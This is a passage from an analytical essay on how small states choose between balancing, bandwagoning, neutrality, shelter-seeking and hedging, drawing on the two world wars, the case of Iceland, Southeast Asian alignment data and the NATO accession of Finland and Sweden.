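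The record of the 1930s gives only partial support to Schweller. Hungary, Bulgaria and Italy joined Germany largely for gain, as he would predict. Romania and Yugoslavia were satisfied states that had preferred to work with France, and they signed the Tripartite Pact only after France had fallen. Weakness made all of these states except Italy dependent on what the great powers did, but it did not make them want an alliance with Germany. In *New Realist Research on Alliances* (1997), Schweller treats the real question as under what conditions states balance or bandwagon, since history shows that they do both.

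### States that join wars already under way

In a broader count, Savic and Shirkey examined states that entered wars between other states after the fighting had begun, from 1816 onwards. They excluded 15 that entered because someone attacked them. Of the remaining 87 voluntary entries, they classified 36 as balancing and 51 as bandwagoning. Ruggiero, in a working paper that uses data on international disputes from 1816 to 2014, also finds that countries tend to bandwagon.

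In 25 of the 51 cases, the state was mainly concerned with territory, either protecting its own land from the winning side or hoping to take someone else's. In the other 26, it wanted something else, such as aid or a powerful country's goodwill. In 23 of those 26, it joined a coalition led by the United States, including 11 cases in the Korean War. Colombia and Ethiopia, for example, sent troops to Korea even though North Korea posed no direct danger to them. These cases fit Schweller's view that states often bandwagon without being threatened, but they have little to do with weak states giving in to a conqueror.

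The total also depends on some debatable classifications. Savic and Shirkey count nine members of the coalition against Iraq in 1990–91 as balancers, while Schweller cites the same coalition as an example of piling on.

States that bandwagoned over territory were surprisingly bad at choosing the winner. They lost 13 times and won 12, whereas balancers won 32 times, lost once and had three stalemates. Savic and Shirkey suggest that balancers are often powerful enough to change the result of a war, while bandwagoners usually are not. Six of the 13 defeats came from the Second World War in Europe. Italy, Romania and Bulgaria are each counted twice in that war, first on Germany's side and later against it.

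## Neutrality and withdrawal in the two world wars

States that joined a war to gain territory often ended up on the losing side. A weak state can avoid that risk by joining neither side. Schroeder called this hiding, and in the twentieth century it usually took the form of neutrality.

Neutrality is a legal status as well as a policy. Archie Simpson, in a chapter of *Realism in Practice* (Orsi, Avgustin and Nurnus 2018), traces its modern rules to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. A neutral state must stay out of other states' wars, treat both sides alike and defend its own territory. In return, the states at war may not attack it. Under the 1907 rules, a neutral's private firms may sell goods, including weapons, to either side, but the neutral may not let a foreign army cross its territory.

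Nobody could make a great power obey these rules, so a neutral's safety depended largely on whether invading it would be worthwhile. Elman defines a small state partly by its inability to defend itself against an "equally motivated" great power. But a great power at war has other uses for its soldiers and usually cares less about the outcome than the state it might invade does. Even a small army can therefore be enough to protect a neutral.

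*Innocent Blood*, Bollt's survey of research on small neutrals, reports that Germany's original plan for the First World War included an invasion of the Netherlands, and that the Dutch army of 200,000 men led German planners to drop the idea. Germany also gained from Dutch neutrality because Dutch ports gave it access to Atlantic trade despite the British blockade.

Belgium lay on the German army's route to Paris and had no such protection. Bollt uses the historian Efraim Karsh's idea of a buffer state, one caught between rival great powers. Each rival has a reason to seize it before the other does. A state with only one great power within reach can be safer, because it can appease that power.

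### How the neutrals fared

The table covers the small European states that were outside each war when it began. It leaves out Turkey and very small states such as Monaco.

| | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the war at the outbreak | 13 | 20 |
| Suffered invasion or occupation | 3: Belgium, Luxembourg, Albania | 12: Finland, Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece, Yugoslavia |
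| Joined a side | 4: Bulgaria (1915), Portugal (1916), Romania (1916), Greece (1917) | 3: Hungary (1940), Romania (1940), Bulgaria (1941) |
| Still neutral at the end | 6: Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | 5: Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |

Most of these states declared neutrality at the outbreak, but Portugal in 1914 and Hungary in 1939 stayed out without doing so. A few others are hard to classify. Greece joined the Allies after British and French troops had landed there in October 1915 and the Allies had forced its king from the throne. Yugoslavia was briefly Germany's ally before Germany invaded it. Finland, which the Soviet Union attacked in November 1939, fought alongside Germany from 1941 to 1944.

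Staying out was by far the most common first response. In the opening days of the First World War, the only small European states at war were Serbia, which Austria-Hungary had attacked, and Montenegro, which came to Serbia's aid. In September 1939, no small European state went to war to help Poland after Germany attacked it, and the only other small European state at war was Slovakia, a German client that took part in the attack.

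This is strong evidence for Schroeder's view that weak states prefer to hide, although it includes some states that faced little danger. Germany could not easily reach Ireland or Portugal in 1939, so their neutrality is weak evidence of how states respond to a threat.

Neutrality lasted to the end in 11 of the 33 cases. It failed more often in the second war, partly because more great powers were attacking neutrals. Germany led the invasion of six of the twelve states that lost their neutrality this way, the Soviet Union attacked or occupied four, Italy attacked Greece, and Britain occupied Iceland to keep Germany out. Assurances gave neutrals little protection. *Neutral States*, a New Zealand newspaper article of 4 September 1939, reported that Germany had promised Norway never to infringe its "inviolability and integrity", but Germany invaded seven months later.

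Only Spain, Sweden and Switzerland stayed neutral through both wars. *Swiss Neutrality Examined* describes Switzerland as a successful outlier. It credits a national culture of armed defence, the country's usefulness as a haven for diplomacy and humanitarian work, and long recognition of its neutrality in international law. Legal recognition can't have been enough by itself, because the great powers had also guaranteed Belgium's neutrality by treaty before 1914.

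### The retreat of the 1930s

Between the wars, many small states hoped that the League of Nations would make hiding unnecessary. The League was an attempt at transcending, since its Covenant was meant to replace alliances with a general duty to oppose aggression. Article 16 required members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant, which could require a small state to take sides against a much stronger neighbour.

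League members imposed sanctions on Italy after it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, but they left out oil, and Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital the following May. On 1 July 1936, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland published a joint declaration on Article 16. In *The Resurrection of Neutrality in Europe*, Morgenthau (1939) lists Belgium as an eighth signatory and regards the declaration as a veiled cancellation of the signatories' obligations.

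A contributor to the Nordic review Le Nord (1939) recalled arguing a year earlier that small states would be safer if the League Covenant no longer obliged them to impose sanctions. The great powers were rearming, and the writer had feared that the League would become the instrument of one group of them.

Belgium's retreat was more striking because it gave up an alliance. Germany had invaded Belgium in 1914 despite its neutrality, so in 1920 Belgium made a military agreement with France. If Belgium was balancing against threats, it should have moved closer to France when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, on Belgium's border, in March 1936. Instead it ended the agreement, and that October King Leopold III announced a policy of independence modelled on those of the Netherlands and Switzerland. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, attributes the break mainly to domestic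 politics. Many Dutch-speaking Belgians distrusted the French alliance, and the government needed their support for rearmament.

In April 1937 Britain and France released Belgium from its duty to help them but repeated their own promises to defend it. Belgium therefore gave up less protection than its move to neutrality suggests. The arrangement resembles buck-passing, except that Belgium also strengthened its army.

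The northern states abandoned automatic sanctions in 1938, after Switzerland did. Since 1920 the League had excused Switzerland from military sanctions but not from economic ones. According to Le Nord's *Chronique trimestrielle* (1938), the League's Council released it from both on 14 May 1938, and the German and Italian governments welcomed this. Later that month, the *Declaration between Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden* (League of Nations, 1938) set out similar neutrality rules for the five states to apply in a foreign war.

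In July the foreign ministers of Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden met in Copenhagen. They declared in a communiqué, reproduced in Andersen (1938), that they no longer regarded sanctions as obligatory for any League member. They meant to stay in the League and judge each case on its merits. Morgenthau notes that Poland and Estonia made similar statements that year. These governments were now free to stay out of a war, but they could no longer expect other members to help them.

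In spring 1939 Hitler offered the Nordic states non-aggression pacts. The Spectator's *Scandinavia and Herr Hitler* (1939) reported that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had jointly refused and restated their neutrality, a policy it traced to the League's failure over Ethiopia. But Denmark, which had a land border with Germany and a very small army, signed a pact at the end of May.

On 23 August 1939, the day Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact, King Leopold spoke for the Oslo Group, seven states that had met in Copenhagen. In the group's *Declaration made by King Leopold* (1939), he asked whether small powers did not have good reason to fear being drawn into a war against their will. Within nine months, foreign armies had invaded every member except Sweden.

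### What the surviving neutrals conceded

In the First World War neither side dominated for long, so neutrals made concessions to both. Denmark mined the Great Belt, a strait leading into the Baltic, at Germany's request in August 1914. Norway traded with both sides but came to depend on Britain for coal, and it put much of its merchant fleet to work for Britain. In March 1918 the Allies seized Dutch ships in their ports. A few weeks later the Netherlands gave in to a German demand to move sand and gravel across its territory, although the Allies objected that Germany would use the material for fortifications.

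Germany was much more dominant on the continent after the summer of 1940, and the remaining neutrals gave it more.

| State | While Germany was winning | After the war turned |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Supplied 8 to 10 million tonnes of iron ore a year, and let German soldiers use its railways from July 1940 | Ended the troop traffic in August 1943, and roughly halved ore deliveries in 1944 |
| Switzerland | Bought German gold for Swiss francs, and gave Germany credit for its purchases | Banned arms exports in autumn 1944, and froze German assets in early 1945 |
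| Portugal | Sold tungsten to both sides | Gave Britain bases in the Azores in 1943, and stopped all tungsten exports in June 1944 |
| Spain | Openly favoured Germany, sold it tungsten and sent volunteers to fight the Soviet Union | Declared neutrality again in October 1943, and cut tungsten sales sharply in May 1944 |

Sweden's ore sales were lawful, but letting German troops cross its territory was hard to reconcile with neutrality. In March 1940 Sweden refused to let British and French troops cross to help Finland. After Germany occupied Norway, Sweden allowed unarmed German soldiers to travel through on their way to and from leave, and they made around two million journeys. In June 1941 it also let a fully armed division of about 15,000 men cross from Norway to Finland for the attack on the Soviet Union. It refused passage to a second division later that summer.

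Bollt, again following Karsh, argues that these concessions protected Sweden because Germany was the only great power in the region by then. Britain was too far away to seize the mines or punish Sweden for supplying Germany. Germany could buy the ore it needed, whereas an invasion would have tied down troops and might have led the Swedes to wreck the mines. Before April 1940, the same ore had made Scandinavia more dangerous, because Britain wanted to stop the shipments along the Norwegian coast and Germany wanted to protect them.

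Swiss finance was valuable to Germany because most neutral suppliers did not want German marks. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, sold gold to the Swiss National Bank for francs, which Germany then spent on goods such as Portuguese tungsten. The Swiss National Bank bought German gold worth about 1.2 billion francs during the war, some of which Germany had taken from the central banks of Belgium and the Netherlands. It bought even more gold from the Allies. The Swiss government also advanced Germany more than a billion francs to pay for Swiss exports. The Axis surrounded Switzerland until Allied troops reached its western border in late summer 1944, but the Swiss National Bank was still taking some German gold in the last weeks of the war.

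Germany needed tungsten from Spain and Portugal for machine tools and armour-piercing shells, especially after its attack on the Soviet Union cut the overland route from Asia. Britain and the United States bought large amounts to keep it from Germany. Once they were winning, they pressed both governments to stop selling. The United States suspended oil shipments to Spain in January 1944, and Spain gave way within about three months. Portugal's ruler, António de Oliveira Salazar, held out until just before the Normandy landings, then banned exports to everyone, which let him present the decision as neutral.

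### Fox's study of small states under pressure

Annette Baker Fox, an American political scientist, described much the same pattern in *The Power of Small States* (1959), a study of how Turkey, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Spain dealt with the great powers during the Second World War. She found that small states tended to move towards whichever side was stronger at the time. This increased shifts in the balance of power, whereas by Waltz's logic small states should have offset them.

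Fox also concluded that small states were best able to refuse great powers when they could convince a great power that it would lose more by using force than it could gain, and when rival great powers wanted different things from them. Turkey was especially good at refusing them. It signed an alliance with Britain and France in October 1939 but stayed out of the fighting when Italy entered the war. It made a friendship treaty with Germany in June 1941 and later sold it chromium, then stopped the sales in April 1944 under Allied pressure.

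Germany's partners behaved as Fox would predict, changing their policies with the fortunes of the war, as Elman and colleagues note. But Fox's own evidence comes from five states in one war, and one of them, Finland, fits poorly. In autumn 1939 it rejected Soviet demands for territory and a naval base, then fought the Soviet Union for over three months with no ally. Giving way to the stronger side is also different from joining it. Sweden supplied Germany and later helped the Allies but never fought for either, so a list of alliances would show no change in its policy between 1939 and 1945.

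### Reiter on experience and threat

Fox's book is about neutrals in wartime, while Reiter studies why small states choose neutrality or alliance in peacetime. He argues that governments draw simple lessons from rare and dramatic events, above all world wars. He expects a state that stayed safe through neutrality in the last war to choose it again, and one that was invaded while neutral to look for an ally.

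Reiter tested this on the choices small powers made after both world wars. He recorded whether each state preferred neutrality or an alliance with a great power, and counted states that wanted an ally but could not find one as preferring alliance. Government policy mostly carries over from one year to the next, so he sampled at intervals to avoid counting one decision many times.

His main explanatory variable was each state's own experience in the previous world war. He counted neutrality as a failure if the state was invaded. To judge whether an alliance had failed, he compared the population a state lost in the war with what it gained in the peace settlement, a measure he admits is crude. He used a second variable to test whether governments learned from what happened to small powers in general. He compared these variables with measures of threat suggested by Walt's theory and based on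 military spending and geography.

A state's own experience was a very powerful predictor of its choice. The level of threat had only marginal effects, some of which may have been the opposite of what Walt would expect.

In *Crucible of Beliefs*, Reiter (1996) went further, concluding that leaders ignore the level of threat and focus on avoiding past mistakes and repeating past successes. The statistics in his earlier article don't fully support this. Leaving out four of the seven variables unrelated to learning barely affected the model's fit, but leaving out all seven made it significantly worse (a test statistic of 14.8, against a threshold of about 14.1 at the 5 per cent level). So although experience mattered much more than threat, at least one other factor also had an effect.

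The table of neutrals fits Reiter's theory well. All six states that were neutral throughout the First World War were neutral again in 1939. Germany invaded three of them, Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands, and all three joined NATO, the American-led alliance, in 1949. Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland, which had escaped invasion, did not join. Reiter acknowledges Belgium's return to neutrality in 1936 as an exception, and notes that nearly all the states that departed from his prediction were non-democracies.

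David Lalman and David Newman suggested another explanation for the difference between the two post-war periods, which is that the global distribution of power after 1945 made alliances more attractive. Reiter replies that this could explain why more states allied, but not why Norway did and Sweden did not. This is a good answer, although location may also explain part of the difference between Norway and Sweden. Norway's Atlantic coast had attracted both Britain and Germany in 1940 and was still valuable to the great powers in 1949.

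Reiter's test also covers only two world wars, so it can show only a limited amount about learning in general. A present danger can change an old policy without another world war. Finland and Sweden, for example, joined NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### Was neutrality a mistake?

In January 1940 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, urged the neutral countries to join Britain and France. He compared them to people feeding a crocodile in the hope that it would eat them last. He seemed to have been right by that summer, when Germany had overrun Denmark, Norway and the Low Countries.

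A small state nevertheless had good reasons to refuse. Bollt describes Michael Palo's argument, which draws on Belgium's position during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. If a buffer state picks a side, its fate depends on that side winning, and forecasts of who will win are often wrong. If it stays neutral, it may escape the war, and if one side invades, the other becomes its ally anyway, so it has lost little by waiting. Belgium stayed out of the war in 1870. Germany invaded it in 1914, but the invasion helped bring Britain into the war against Germany.

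Palo's argument is weaker where an ally's help depends on preparation. On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft came down in Belgium carrying parts of the plan to attack through the Low Countries. Belgium warned its neighbours but refused to admit French and British troops before an invasion. When Germany attacked in May, those troops had to rush to positions they had not been able to prepare. The Dutch and Belgian armies had about thirty divisions between them, more than twice as many as Britain had in France, but neither country had a proper joint plan with the Allies. The Dutch army surrendered within five days and the Belgian army within three weeks.

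Even a full alliance might not have saved them. The decisive German breakthrough came against the French at Sedan, south of the main Belgian defences, when the best French mobile forces were already committed further north. Better planning could have left the Allies with more reserves to meet it, but could not have made up for their mistakes about where the main attack would come. An alliance in 1936 or 1937, when Germany was weaker, would have had a better chance of preventing the war, but Belgium was then moving away from alliances.

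The northern states had less to offer one another. Finland needed help in November 1939, but Sweden sent only weapons, money and about 8,000 volunteers. Sending its army would have put Sweden at war with the Soviet Union, while Germany, which had a pact with Moscow, was close by. Both Britain and Germany threatened Norway. Britain laid mines in Norwegian waters on 8 April 1940, the day before the German invasion, and had troops ready to land if Germany reacted.

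The claim that neutrality let Germany take the small states one at a time is therefore partly true. Germany attacked Denmark and Norway together, then the three Low Countries together a month later, and none of the five had organised a common defence with the others. But of the twelve neutral states that were invaded or occupied in the second war, half had their neutrality violated first by a power other than Germany. Most of the rest could have stopped Germany only with large and timely help from Britain and France, which had just failed to save Poland. Neutrality was a reasonable choice for most of these states, but it made all of them easier to attack. This is the collective-action problem again, and Belgium was best placed to address it because it already had a powerful ally.

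The neutrals that survived also depended on the states that fought. In the summer of 1940, German staff officers drew up plans to invade Switzerland, but Hitler never ordered the attack and turned against the Soviet Union instead. If Germany had won there, Sweden and Switzerland would have had no rival great power on the continent to help them resist German demands.

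## Seeking protection, shared rules and ties to both sides

The neutrals that survived the Second World War benefited from the Allied victory, but nobody had promised to protect them. A weak state that wants such a promise usually has to give something in return, and shelter theory is about this exchange. The Icelandic political scientist Baldur Thorhallsson developed it with Alyson Bailes, Bradley Thayer and others, who thought that standard alliance theory overlooked much of what small states want from larger ones.

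### What shelter provides and what it costs

In *The Theory of Shelter*, Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018) distinguish three kinds of shelter. Political shelter is military or diplomatic backing, along with rules that discourage large states from using force. Economic shelter includes loans, a shared currency and access to a bigger market. Societal shelter is access to foreign universities, ideas and technology that a small population can't produce by itself. All three can make a crisis less likely, bring help during one and speed up recovery.

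In return for protection, the small state mainly gives up freedom of action. The protector may attach conditions to its help or interfere in the small state's politics, and the small state may have to support policies it dislikes.

An alliance in Walt's sense has a target, so we would expect it to weaken once the target stops being dangerous. Small states need markets and lenders whether or not anyone threatens them, so their need for shelter can outlast a threat. Bailes, Thayer and Thorhallsson (2016), in *Alliance theory and alliance 'shelter'*, add that domestic needs shape these relationships as much as foreign dangers do. They found that shelter explained the alignments of Armenia, Cuba and Singapore better than traditional alliance theory, though three cases are too few to show how common shelter-seeking is.

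The theory's definition of shelter is also a problem. Thorhallsson and Steinsson count a relationship as shelter only if it does the small state more good than harm, so it is partly true by definition that small states do well under shelter. *Small states shelter diplomacy* calls the idea promising but underdeveloped and in need of testing.

### Iceland loses its protector

Iceland's 1951 agreement to host American forces began partly as balancing. According to *Do Small States Need ‘Alliance Shelter’?* (Thorhallsson and Bailes, 2017), the Korean War had alarmed the Icelandic government, which feared that NATO membership alone would not deter a Soviet attack or a socialist coup.

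The arrangement soon provided much more than defence. Thorhallsson estimates in *Shelter Theory and Iceland* that the American base accounted for 2 to 5 per cent of Iceland's economy. The United States also paid to run the country's international airport and helped it obtain loans and trade agreements. Iceland gained some leverage over its protectors too. In the Cod Wars, it extended its fishing limits against British objections and prevailed each time, partly because the United States and NATO valued its location. The drawbacks were mostly political, since the base divided Icelanders for decades.

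In 2006 the United States closed the base. When Iceland's banks collapsed two years later, the United States refused to help, though it gave financial aid to several other countries. Thorhallsson argues that it refused because Iceland no longer mattered to American strategy. The European Union also refused, because Iceland was not a member, and then supported Britain and the Netherlands when they demanded compensation for their citizens' lost savings. Iceland considered a Russian loan, and in 2010 it agreed to a currency swap with China.

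Iceland still wanted protection after the Soviet threat ended, as shelter theory would predict. But the United States had offered protection largely because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It increased its military activity around Iceland again only when Russia became more active in the North Atlantic. The theory is therefore better at explaining why small states want shelter than why large states provide it. A state facing a hegemon with no rival might want shelter just as much but find that only the hegemon offers it.

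Thorhallsson suggests that organisations with binding rules may be more reliable than a single protector. But in August 2026 Icelanders voted by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent against resuming talks on joining one such organisation, the European Union, as The Brussels Times reported in *Iceland votes against EU membership talks* (2026). The Malta Independent's *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026) described the vote as a choice between geopolitical stability and national control. Iceland already had access to the EU's market without membership, so voters were refusing to give up more control for more shelter rather than rejecting shelter altogether.

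### Rules that the great powers wrote

Other weak states have tried transcending, which means relying on common rules to remove a threat. The most ambitious set of rules before the twentieth century was the Concert of Europe, under which the great powers settled dangerous disputes together after 1815. Schroeder called the settlement behind it the most successful peace treaty of all time.

Belgium was one beneficiary. When it revolted against its Dutch king in 1830, France might have tried to absorb it, and the other powers might have fought to prevent that. Instead, the five great powers met in London and recognised Belgium's independence, and in 1839 they guaranteed its neutrality.

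Such a commitment did not protect Denmark. In 1852 the same five powers declared that keeping the Danish monarchy's territory intact was in Europe's interest. Twelve years later two of them, Prussia and Austria, took Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark by force, and the other three did not intervene.

Scholars disagree about why the Concert worked as well as it did. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, criticises Slantchev for attributing too much to the powers' satisfaction with their borders and too little to the norms they had come to share. Humphreys also discusses Robert Jervis's claim that concerts arise only after a major war against a potential hegemon. If Jervis is right, transcending on this scale depends on earlier balancing, because the great powers cooperate only after defeating the state that threatened them all. Transcending would then be of little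 use to states that face a hegemon now.

The League of Nations, unlike the Concert, gave small states a vote. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018) argues that small states tend to prefer such organisations because they reduce differences in power, make diplomacy easier and constrain large states. In the 1920s, however, the League constrained small states more effectively than large ones. When Greek troops entered Bulgaria in October 1925 after a border shooting, the League's Council told Greece to withdraw, and Greece complied and paid compensation.

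Two years earlier, Greece had been the victim when Italy bombarded and occupied Corfu after unknown gunmen killed an Italian general on Greek soil. Greece appealed to the League, but Mussolini denied that the League had any authority in the matter. A conference of Allied ambassadors settled the dispute instead and made Greece pay Italy 50 million lire. Many small states then supported the Geneva Protocol of 1924, which would have made arbitration compulsory, but Britain rejected it the following year.

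### Alliances that restrain the ally

A state can also try to restrain a dangerous power by allying with it. In a 1976 essay on alliances between 1815 and 1945, Schroeder found that governments often used alliances to control their partners. Germany's 1879 alliance with Austria-Hungary, for example, was directed against Russia, but it also gave Bismarck influence over Austrian policy in the Balkans. He used that influence in the crisis of 1887–88, when he refused to support an Austrian war of choice against Russia.

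McMillan (2007) uses the term "grouping" for a similar practice in the Concert. In 1827 Britain and France joined Russia in trying to mediate between the Ottoman Empire and Greek rebels, partly so that Russia would not act alone. This only partly worked, since Russia still went to war with the Ottomans the next year.

In *Warring Friends*, Pressman (2012) finds the same motive in more recent alliances in Europe and Asia. When the United States agreed to defend Taiwan in 1954, it also got Taiwan to promise not to attack mainland China without American consent.

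In most of these cases, a strong state was restraining a weaker one or one of its equals. A weak state has less to threaten its protector with, though Iceland did so successfully in its disputes over fishing. Turney (2017), who studied bilateral alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003, treats unequal alliances as an exchange in which the major power gains influence and the minor one gains a security guarantee. Restraint also lasts only as long as the stronger ally wants it. Bismarck had used Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary to prevent a war, but in July 1914 Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and the alliance helped to start the First World War.

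Schroeder's finding is another reason to distrust counts based on lists of alliances. A state that allies with a dangerous power in order to restrain it will look like a bandwagoner unless the historian knows why it formed the alliance.

### Hedging in Indonesia and Vietnam

Many south-east Asian governments avoid choosing between China and the United States. Kuik (2026), in *Actively Choosing Not to Choose*, argues that small powers know they should take sides only when they face an unambiguous threat and have a credible ally. If they take sides in other circumstances, they risk being drawn into a war or abandoned in one. While the great powers are at peace, they also compete for small states' support, so a state that sides with neither can gain benefits from both.

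States that hedge cooperate extensively with both sides, unlike wartime neutrals, which limited what they did for either. Indonesia, for example, has avoided alliances since independence. In April 2025 its foreign and defence ministers began joint talks with China's, and that November it signed a security treaty with Australia, an American ally.

Vietnam was formally allied with the Soviet Union from 1978 to 1991. It now gives the same top rank of partnership to China, Russia, the United States and eleven other countries. In August 2021, shortly before the American vice-president arrived in Hanoi, the Vietnamese prime minister assured the Chinese ambassador that Vietnam did not align with one country against another.

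Governments rarely describe their policy as hedging, as Kuik points out elsewhere, so researchers infer it from governments' actions. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Anatomy of Choice Alignment Index* does this for ten countries from 1995 to 2024. It combines twenty indicators, including trade, arms supplies, military exercises and votes at the United Nations. Most are ratios. If a country imports $3 billion of goods from the United States and $9 billion from China, it scores 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25 out of 100, on that indicator. A country's position is the average of its twenty scores, where 0 is full alignment with China and 100 is full alignment with the United States. The index defines hedging as an average score between 45 and 55.

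| Country | 1995–2009 | 2010–2024 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| Singapore | 54 | 48 | 48 |
| Malaysia | 52 | 47 | 46 |
| Indonesia | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| Vietnam | 41 | 45 | 44 |
| Brunei | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Thailand | 51 | 44 | 43 |
| Cambodia | 43 | 33 | 29 |
| Laos | 33 | 25 | 26 |
| Myanmar | 26 | 24 | 23 |

Between the first fifteen years and the second, every country except Vietnam moved towards China, and Indonesia moved furthest. By the index's rule, only Singapore and Malaysia were hedging in 2019–2024. But Khong Yuen Foong, who co-led the project, also named Brunei and Vietnam as hedgers in an interview with the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025). He left out Indonesia, which has the same score as Vietnam and is one of Kuik's two main examples.

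The averages can mislead. Indonesia's score for economic ties fell from 67 to 33 between the two periods, while its military score fell from 79 to 66, which still leaned towards the United States. Trading mainly with one power while training with the other is a common way to hedge, yet Indonesia's average falls just outside the hedging range.

Vietnam's move towards the United States is also smaller than it seems. Two indicators, China's aggressive acts against Vietnam and Vietnam's negative signals to China, rose by 30 and 51 points. The sum of these rises, divided by twenty, is about four points, which accounts for all of Vietnam's net change. Vietnam was quarrelling more with China, but this does not mean it had grown closer to the United States in other respects.

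The index also can't distinguish hedging from hiding. A country scores 50 for debt whether it owes both powers the same amount or owes neither anything. The *Anatomy of Choice Alignment Index (AOCAI) Description* (2025) acknowledges that the index also treats any gain for one power as a loss for the other, and that it ignores ties with American partners such as Japan and Australia, so it probably understates American influence.

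Even so, six of the ten countries scored between 43 and 48 in the latest period, and only the Philippines was clearly on the American side. This is good evidence that few of China's neighbours in the region have balanced firmly against it. Khong attributes the drift towards China to trade, geography, doubts about American staying power and rulers' concern for their own political survival. His data end before Donald Trump's second-term tariffs. Respondents to a 2026 regional survey narrowly preferred China if they had to choose, but Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* reports that more of them worried about China's growing influence than welcomed it.

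Hedging works only while both powers tolerate it. Ukraine tried to keep close ties with Russia while negotiating a trade and association agreement with the European Union. In 2013 Russia pressured the Ukrainian government to abandon the agreement, and it did. Mass protests brought that government down, and Russia seized Crimea in early 2014.

### Finland and Sweden join NATO

Kuik's two conditions for taking sides, a clear threat and a reliable ally, fit Finland and Sweden's decisions to apply to join NATO in 2022 well. Sweden had stayed out of alliances in 1949, after talks on a Scandinavian defence union failed. Finland had little choice but to stay out during the Cold War, because its 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union barred it from joining an alliance against the Soviets.

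Finland and Sweden moved gradually towards the West after the Cold War. They joined the European Union in 1995, and agreed to closer defence cooperation with NATO after Russia took Crimea. Wieslander describes them as NATO's informal allies by 2016, and argues that Sweden's government recognised the Russian threat but was reluctant to go further partly because of domestic politics.

However, an informal ally has no guarantee of protection. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a NATO partner, in February 2022, NATO members sent weapons but no troops to fight. Finnish public support for joining NATO, long at around a quarter, reached about three-quarters by May. Finland and Sweden applied that month. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024.

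NATO had been admitting new members since 1999, so the availability of a protector can't explain why Finland and Sweden applied in 2022. The increased threat from Russia can explain it, although the war in Georgia in 2008 and the seizure of Crimea in 2014 had not been enough to make them apply. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, which are further from Russia, did not apply.

In Walt's terms, Finland and Sweden were balancing when they joined NATO, because they allied against Russia, the country that threatened them. Waltz's definition oddly makes this bandwagoning, because NATO is much stronger than Russia and they joined the stronger side. They were also partly seeking shelter, since both accepted a loss of freedom in return for protection. Sweden tightened its terrorism laws and lifted restrictions on arms exports to Turkey to overcome Turkish objections, and in December 2023 both countries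 signed agreements giving American forces access to bases on their territory.

Balancing seems to describe the decision to join NATO better than seeking shelter does. Finland and Sweden already got most of the economic and societal shelter they needed from the European Union, and they brought capable armed forces to the alliance, whereas Iceland had none to bring. A clearer test would come if the Russian threat faded, because a state that joined only to balance against Russia would have less reason to stay, while one seeking shelter would still want to be a member.

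Their protection still depends heavily on the United States, and a protector can threaten its ally as well as abandon it. In January 2025 Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, which had been America's ally since 1949. Finland has a fallback if its allies don't help, because it kept conscription after the Cold War and can mobilise about 280,000 soldiers.

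## Five centuries of great-power coalitions, on land and at sea

Finland and Sweden sought protection from Russia's army by joining NATO, whose leading member, the United States, is across an ocean and has the world's strongest navy. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, report a similar pattern among great powers over five centuries. Great powers often allied against a state that came close to dominating Europe on land, but they allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

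The main statistical evidence on balancing comes from five centuries of great-power coalitions, a far longer period than Walt's survey of the Middle East covers. At least on land, this evidence supports balance-of-power theory more than Schroeder's reading of European diplomacy does.

### Coalitions against the strongest land power

Levy and Thompson studied Europe first. *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (2002), an early version of that study, notes that scholars had rarely if ever tested systematically whether states balance against hegemonic threats. The finished study, published in 2005, covers 1495 to 1999, starting in the year Spain, the Holy Roman Emperor, the Pope, Venice and Milan allied against a French invasion of Italy.

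The study examines whether great powers were more likely to form a coalition against the leading land power when that power held a larger share of military strength on land. A later paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007), summarises the finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers.

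So being the strongest state on the continent was not enough to provoke a coalition. This fits the idea that balancing is burdensome and that governments put it off until the danger is serious. Versions of the theory in which states respond to every shift in power fit less well.

The coalitions against Louis XIV fit this pattern, as do earlier ones against the Habsburgs, who ruled Spain, Austria and much of Italy. In the 1530s Francis I of France allied with the Ottoman sultan against the Habsburg emperor Charles V, which scandalised other Christian rulers. In 1596 France, England and the Dutch Republic allied against Charles's son, Philip II of Spain.

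Schroeder's finding that most states hid or bandwagoned does not necessarily contradict this result, because counting coalitions is different from counting each state's choices. Suppose there are six great powers, and in each of ten periods two of the five weaker ones ally against the strongest. There is a balancing coalition in every period, but only 20 of the 50 individual choices, or 40 per cent, are to balance. The Napoleonic Wars were much like this, with great powers fighting Napoleon in turn while others stayed neutral or allied with him.

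Five centuries also contain few separate tests. Historians usually list only about five serious attempts to dominate Europe by land: one by the Habsburgs, two by France (under Louis XIV and Napoleon) and two by Germany. Each lasted for years, and coalitions tend to persist from year to year, so many of the observations come from the same episode.

Wars complicate the relationship further, because a coalition can make its target look more dominant by forcing it to mobilise. The French army roughly doubled between the 1680s and the war of 1689–97, in which France fought most of western Europe. Counting soldiers can also understate a state's power. In the 1930s the United States had the world's largest economy but a small army. McCallion's (2024) explainer on the balance of power, *Grand strategy*, accordingly treats economy and population as especially important sources of military strength.

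### Coalitions against the leading sea power

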